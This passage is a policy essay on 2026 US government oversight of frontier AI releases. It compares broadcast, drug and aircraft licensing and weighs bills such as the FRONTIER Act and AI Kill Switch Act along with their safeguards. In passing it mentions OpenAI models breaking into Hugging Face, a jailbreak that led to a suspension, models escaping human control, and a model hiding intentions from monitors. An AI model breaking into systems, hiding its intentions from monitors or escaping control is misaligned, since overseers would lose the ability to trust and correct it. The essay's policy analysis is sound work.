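Restrictions can also reach researchers who never dealt with the NSA. In the essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the academic cryptographer Grubbs (2026) reports that Anthropic has barred all customers, including vetted security professionals, from using its models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Anthropic expects the ban to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models but concedes that it may block some legitimate work, such as research in number theory. That tiny share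 could still include much of a small academic field's work. Grubbs fears that the NSA could use AI safeguards to gain the control over academic cryptography that it failed to gain in earlier decades.

In 1981 a mathematician could ignore the NSA and keep working with pencil and paper. A researcher whose work relies on a hosted model depends on the company that runs it, which can shut out a whole field by changing one setting. Open-weight models are an alternative, but an inferior one for now.

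VandeHei also claims that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" without publicity. The article doesn't include the models' names or any details of what officials did. If the claim is accurate, the government already had much more power over releases in practice than the voluntary framework suggests.

### Nixon and the Washington Post's stations

American broadcasters need licences because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) grants and renews the licences according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The law forbids the FCC to censor programmes, but this standard is so broad that an owner can't be sure what might count against a station.

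In 1972 a broadcast licence lasted three years. The Washington Post was investigating the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, and its parent company owned television stations in Florida whose licences would soon expire. On 15 September, in a conversation captured by his office recording system, President Nixon told two aides that the newspaper would have "damnable, damnable problems" and mentioned that its owner would have to renew its licences.

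Around the new year, several groups asked the FCC to give them the company's licences in Jacksonville and Miami. Some of the challengers had ties to Nixon, including a former finance chairman of his Florida campaign. Nobody proved that the White House had organised the challenges. Katharine Graham, the Post's publisher, later wrote that the company's share price fell by more than half and that defending the licences cost over $1 million. The newspaper continued its investigation, and the company kept both stations.

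CBS was more accommodating. In October 1972 its evening news broadcast a 14-minute report on Watergate and planned another of similar length. Nixon's aide Charles Colson called the network's chairman, William Paley, to complain. Paley then objected to the first report, and CBS News cut the second to about eight minutes. Colson had no power over CBS's licences, but he spoke for a president who appointed the members of the FCC.

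That December Clay Whitehead, the White House's head of telecommunications policy, proposed extending broadcast licences from three years to five, which station owners badly wanted. In the same speech he warned local stations that they would be accountable at renewal for bias in the network news they carried. The proposal never became law.

The short licence term made all of this more effective. An owner who had just won a renewal was less than three years from the next one. AI developers may need clearance for each new model, so they would face such decisions even more often.

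### Jimmy Kimmel's suspension

Licences now last eight years, so in September 2025 most television stations were years away from their next renewal, but officials had other ways to put pressure on them. On 17 September the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, criticised the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel on a podcast for his remarks about the political reaction to the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Carr said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way", and that there would be more work for the FCC unless companies took action over Kimmel.

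Hours later Nexstar, which owned many of ABC's local affiliates, said it would stop showing the programme. ABC then suspended it indefinitely, and Sinclair, another large owner of stations, also dropped it. The FCC had not issued an order, opened a licence case or imposed a fine over the remarks.

Nexstar needed the FCC's approval for its $6.2 billion purchase of a rival, Tegna, and the deal would take it over a national limit on station ownership. The company said it decided to replace Kimmel's show without speaking to the FCC, and its managers may have disliked his remarks. But it had far more to lose from an unfriendly FCC than from replacing a late-night comedy show. By the leverage calculation used earlier for AI developers, such a small demand would be worth accepting even if refusing it raised the risk to the merger only slightly.

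ABC also faced pressure from the other side. Customers cancelled subscriptions to services owned by its parent company, Disney, and hundreds of performers protested. The Republican senator Ted Cruz compared Carr's words to a gangster's. ABC brought the show back on 23 September, and Nexstar and Sinclair resumed it three days later. Carr denied having threatened ABC's licences.

ABC's reversal suggests that publicity limits this kind of pressure. Millions of viewers noticed when Kimmel went off the air, but they would not notice if an AI company delayed an unannounced model or quietly changed how its models answered questions about the president, and the company would have good reason not to tell them.

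Vague criteria helped Carr too. He cited stations' duty to serve the public interest and an old FCC policy against deliberately distorting the news. That policy fits a comedian's monologue poorly, but because Carr made no formal decision, there was no FCC ruling for a judge to check against it. A company could have sued over the threat itself, under the rule against informal coercion that the Supreme Court reaffirmed in Vullo, but its opponent would have been the agency that was about to decide on its merger.

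### Why drug and aircraft approval is different

Licensing doesn't always seem to give governments this kind of power. Drug companies and aircraft makers can't sell a new product without permission, and they also have plenty of other business with the government. Yet American officials have seldom used these approvals to demand political favours.

One reason is that the tests are specific. Before airlines can carry passengers in a large new aeroplane, for example, its maker must show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds using only half of the exits. A politician who wants to punish the maker for criticising the president can't easily claim that the aeroplane failed. A drug company has to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that its product works, and specialists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record the reasons for their decisions. Approval also normally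 lasts until the company gives it up or officials find a problem, so companies don't have to worry about regular renewals.

Officials also have less to gain from abusing their control over drugs and passenger jets than over frontier models, which can produce text that criticises the government and help an intelligence agency read email.

| | Broadcast licence | New drug | US review of AI models |
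|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The public interest | Evidence of safety and effectiveness from trials | A classified score for cyber ability |
| Time to decide | Often open-ended if someone objects | A usual target of about 6 to 12 months | 30 days before partners get access, then no limit |
| Renewal | Every eight years | None in the ordinary case | A new review for each covered model |
| Does the product carry political speech? | Yes | No | Yes |
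| Court review | Yes, but an informal threat leaves no decision to appeal | Yes, with a scientific record | No enforceable rights under the executive order |

Specific criteria do not stop every abuse. In 2011 the FDA was ready to let people of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it a year before a presidential election. In 2013 a federal judge found that the decision had been politically motivated and ordered the government to lift the restrictions on emergency contraception. The judge could reach that conclusion because the FDA's scientists had written down why they considered the drug safe and because the decision could be compared with those on other drugs. Even so, the dispute over non-prescription sales had lasted more than a decade. Aircraft approval is also open to abuse. In January 2026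 President Trump threatened to withdraw certification from Canadian-built aircraft because Canada had not approved several American business jets.

An agency that avoids political interference can still depend too much on the companies it supervises. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

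AI reviewers can't simply copy the drug and aircraft rules, because they have much less experience to draw on. Engineers know what an aircraft evacuation test measures, and it remains useful for decades, whereas a test of an AI model's hacking ability can become too easy within months. AI review is therefore vague partly because the science is immature, but that doesn't justify the secrecy about procedure that Chilson criticised.

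## What safeguards could let a state block dangerous models without abusing the power?

When the Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, it did not have to publish its evidence, set an end date or defend the order under the ordinary rules for court review. Most reform proposals would still let the government stop a dangerous model but would add requirements like these. Others would separate the officials who judge a model from those who want to use it. Nearly every safeguard would make the government act somewhat more slowly or less secretly. By early December, Congress had not passed any of the bills that contain these safeguards.

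### Two bills for an emergency power

The most detailed text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would not need approval to release one, but the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model would have to contribute to the incident in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping human control.

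The same month, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after an incident.

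| | FRONTIER Act, July version | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of CISA |
| What triggers it | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding | No expiry date |
| Challenge within the department | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | A petition within 48 hours; no answer in five days counts as a refusal |
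| Challenge in court | Normally only after a final order | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| What Congress receives | The order, within three days | A report, with no deadline |
| Largest civil penalty | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Officials could use the Kill Switch Act only after an incident, so they would find it hard to threaten a company about to launch a model. But they would also have to wait for an incident even if tests had shown one was likely. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that its models' break-in at Hugging Face would not have counted. After issuing an order, however, officials would face fewer limits than under the FRONTIER Act.

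### Published criteria

Publishing the criteria makes it harder for officials to invent a reason for a delay or to treat similar models differently. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of more than 25 organisations from left and right sent a letter asking the White House to publish its testing framework. The advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition, which argued that secrecy favours the largest companies because officials had left most smaller and open-source developers out of their briefings.

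A government can keep its test questions secret, as examination boards do, to stop developers from training their models to pass. But even a published standard can leave officials a lot of freedom. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", and officials would have to predict a disaster larger than any that an AI model has yet caused.

A numerical limit would leave less room for interpretation. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people "in control of the future" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability and revise those limits over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding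 a limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

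Officials could not easily manipulate a perplexity score to punish a critic. But someone would still have to decide whether a company's safeguards were adequate at each limit, and if the government made that decision, it would regain most of the discretion that the score was supposed to remove.

### Time limits and written reasons

Officials can hold back a model without refusing permission. In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht imagines reviewers who "call back on Monday instead of Friday" and let the release slip a little further each time. A fixed time limit on review prevents this if the developer may release the model when the time runs out. The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 doesn't work this way, because it restricts only how long the government can have access before trusted partners do.

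A deadline can also lead to bad decisions. Reviewers who don't understand a model by day 30 may block it to be safe, and a developer may hand over documents late to use up the time. The review period could start when the developer has supplied everything, with one extension for stated reasons. A longer limit would make sense for open-weight models because their release is permanent.

The FRONTIER Act puts time limits on orders but not on reviews. A first order could last 45 days and a final order 90 more, so a developer could lose a model for 135 days before the commerce secretary had to make a new finding. That is about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time open-weight models need to catch up in cyber ability.

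Written reasons make it harder to use safety as a pretext. In June, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would have to describe what makes the model dangerous and state the conditions for lifting the restriction. If the developer could fix the problem, the order would have to specify how. The secretary would have to cancel the order once the conditions were met, and could not keep adding new conditions.

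Writing all this down takes little time, but attackers might learn from the reasons how to get around a model's safeguards, so the bill allows redactions and classified annexes. Only final orders, renewals and cancellations must be published, so a first order that simply expired after 45 days could stay secret.

### Judges and Congress

A court can cancel an order that has no good basis, but under the FRONTIER Act a judge normally could not consider the first order until the secretary had replaced it with a final one. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. That exception might not cover a claim that officials had used a valid power to punish a critic, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won against the Pentagon in San Francisco.

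Until then, the developer could ask for a hearing in the Commerce Department. The developer would see all the information behind the order, and the secretary would have to justify the restriction, although the secretary could choose the hearing officer. Once the case reached court, the developer would have a much better chance than under export control, because a judge could cancel an order for being arbitrary. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. That would protect the public from a dangerous model, but the developer of a safe one would lose sales while it waited for a ruling.

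The bill would also bar officials from using another law to avoid these rules. If they restricted a model largely because of an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to follow the bill's procedure, and the developer could sue over any other action with that purpose or effect. This wording might even cover an informal request. But officials could still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign nationals.

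The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress should also be able to override a restriction. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without sending the cancellation to the president, who may veto it. If the president wanted to keep the restriction, Congress would therefore usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override it.

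Congress would have more influence if restrictions expired unless it voted to extend them, because the president would then need its support. But a harmful model could return to the market because legislators were in recess or occupied with other disputes, so this rule suits long restrictions better than the first few weeks of an emergency.

### Separating the reviewers from the users

The NSA has its own uses for the models it reviews. Leicht wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to stay involved, because political oversight becomes harder once the important information is classified. Both July bills give the emergency power to civilian departments, but the June directive also came from one, and the commerce secretary answers to the president. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security and could ignore that official's advice. *The FRONTIER Act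 barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the July version does to set up the office that would run the system.

A stricter rule would forbid the agency that tests a model from using it for anything else. Congress imposed a similar separation when it split the Atomic Energy Commission. NSA specialists could still help CAISI test a model over a supervised connection to the developer's servers, without taking a copy. Testing might be slower, and the specialists might not be able to explain classified methods to civilian colleagues.

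Neither July bill contains this rule. The FRONTIER Act also excludes lawful government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the secretary could not use the emergency power to stop the NSA from lawfully hacking foreign systems with a model. Both bills would restrain officials who want to withhold a model from others but would do little to stop officials from exploiting their own early access.

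Giving defenders the model on the same day as the government would help with that second problem, because software makers could look for the same flaws immediately. But it would also increase the risk of theft or leaks and give reviewers less time to find a problem before outsiders could use the model.

The same principle can apply within government. Davidson and colleagues, who wrote about AI-enabled coups, favour sharing capabilities among several independent groups. Congressional staff with access to a model could check what officials said about it. Requiring that both main parties' committees get access at the same time would prevent the election-year favouritism that the Center for American Progress fears.

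### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator gives judges and legislators a second opinion on whether a model is dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license independent verification organisations. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each have to hire one. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

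Fathom, which promotes independent verification, likes that evaluators would compete and could improve their methods without a new law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also praises this flexibility. Leicht argues that if outside evaluators are better at testing than the NSA, intelligence agencies can't claim that only they have the necessary skill. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups, had already investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident.

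However, the evaluators would depend on both the developers and the government. A developer would choose and hire its evaluator, as it does an ordinary auditor. The government could revoke an evaluator's licence, so a hostile administration might press the evaluator to exaggerate a risk. The bill requires checks on conflicts of interest and annual reports on the evaluators' independence from the industry, but not on their independence from the government. It would also protect evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which might attract more of them but would give them less reason to be careful.

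### Access logs and whistleblowers

The access logs that the August framework reportedly requires could reveal whether officials had used a safety test as cover for surveillance. They would be a much stronger safeguard if the reviewing agency could not edit them and an inspector general or a congressional committee could read them. Logging hardly slows the work, but it creates a sensitive record that foreign spies would want to steal.

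Logs don't record a conversation in which an official asks a company for a favour, so someone who was present has to report it. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, but the sponsors' summary of the July version mentions no such protection. Leicht considers such protection essential, including for people whose work connects AI companies with the defence establishment. An engineer stationed at the NSA, for example, would need a safe way to report misuse to Congress. Little secrecy is lost if whistleblowers can take classified evidence to cleared investigators instead of the press.

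### The June suspension under different rules

If three such safeguards had been in force on 12 June, the government could have blocked only a model that gave attackers substantially more help than models already available to the public. The restriction would have ended after 30 days, and a judge would have had to rule within ten days if the developer objected.

Officials could still have acted that Friday evening, but they would have had to explain in writing how the jailbreak met the standard. Anthropic's best answer would have been that GPT-5.5 could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. The government could then have tested the technique on more important software, which would have helped settle the dispute.

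The judge would have ruled by 22 June. If Anthropic had won, its models would have returned at least eight days earlier than they did. If the government had won, it could have kept them offline until 12 July, 12 days longer than it did. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the suspension, which lasted 18 days, but Anthropic and its customers would have known the latest date the suspension could end.

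The published standard would have made a bigger difference. If officials were really waiting for the government to strengthen its own systems, they would have had to state that reason in the order, and a judge could have asked how it related to the standard. They would also have had little reason to restrict access by nationality, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Two weeks later, OpenAI could have compared GPT-5.6 with the standard before deciding whether to accept a limited launch.

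The new rules would not have affected the private request to Anthropic to pause its launch or the commerce secretary's reported phone call to Altman, because neither was an order that a judge could review. Requiring officials to record such requests and report them to Congress would fill this gap, as long as someone disclosed any request that officials left out.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have had to claim that the models could soon contribute to dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A few minor vulnerabilities would not have proved that. Congress would have received the order by 15 June. But the suspension ended on day 18, probably before Anthropic's hearing would have finished and the company could have gone to court over the evidence. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials probably could not have acted, because the bill's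 list of incidents does not include a jailbreak that has caused no serious harm.

### Whether the state should have this power at all

Leicht calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He expects the state to take control of frontier AI because the dangers are real, and because governments have long absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. AI companies also depend on large data centres, investors and official goodwill, so they are easier to control than the programmers who spread encryption in the 1990s. A government could also protect its control by using advanced AI to watch for rivals. Leicht therefore thinks dividing the power among agencies, Congress and outside evaluators is more useful than resisting it.

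The events of 2026 support much of this prediction but don't make it certain. The government let both companies release their models within weeks, and officials cut the proposed 90-day review to 30 days. Leicht answers that some control usually remains after each retreat. He also concedes that none of his measures is "government-proof" against the most hostile officials.

The Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion, starting from distrust of the current president. It accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure and court review whichever law officials use. Applying these requirements under any law would close the gap the FRONTIER Act leaves when officials give another reason for acting.

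Opponents of approval systems worry that any new power will grow. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The bill requires an incident first, but one kind of incident is a model hiding an "intention" from a monitoring system, and officials could interpret that broadly. Opponents can also argue that not creating the power is safer than creating it with good safeguards, because a government willing to abuse it may ignore its limits.

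The weakness of this argument is that the government already acts without such a law. Rejecting the FRONTIER Act would leave export control and informal pressure in place, so opponents would be more consistent if they also supported narrowing those older powers.

Rules could also require evidence from companies without giving officials a veto over releases. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the results and helps the government check them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this a critical first step and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue for limits on development and release that outsiders can verify and audit. Such rules give officials less leverage over a launch, but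 they might not stop a dangerous model in time.

Supporters of stronger licensing consider that risk too great. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that when Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, a safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". By the time a risk is imminent, the developer may already have released the model. A licence avoids this by making the developer prove that the model is safe before release, but it also gives officials leverage at every release, which makes safeguards against abuse even more important.

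The administration prefers a framework that is voluntary and secret. It can change such a framework quickly as models improve, without waiting for Congress, and companies may be more open with officials who are not formally regulating them. But the administration would keep much of this flexibility if it published the procedure, because officials could still revise it at any time. Developers would also know which version applied to them.

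### What the new Congress could do

None of the bills was close to becoming law in the autumn. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress in September, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, had pushed for the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

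By early December, legislators had proposed stronger measures. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act, none of them would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan; Obernolte had not formally joined | Outside evaluators, with no binding federal safety standards |
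| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Outside evaluators, and approval before any release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside companies, and binding safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow. This would give a government agency some of the control that OpenAI wants companies to exercise by agreement among themselves. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. But the commerce secretary's power to halt models would start almost immediately. If the safety standards were among the delayed measures, for over a year officials could halt models without criteria for doing so, which is the problem that arose in June.

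Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Oversight is the easier of the two, because it doesn't need the president's signature. Committee chairs can hold hearings on the June directive, call the officials who made the decision and subpoena the unpublished framework. The administration could resist in court, possibly for years, but a committee could also subpoena AI companies for their copies or notes of what officials showed them.

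A new law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats would therefore have to win over Republicans, such as those who sponsored the July bills, or attach the safeguards to a spending or defence bill that the president wants to sign. Leicht argued for passing something before the election because officials would gain more control while Congress waited. He also warned that Congress tends to give the executive more power when it legislates in a crisis, as it did with the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks.
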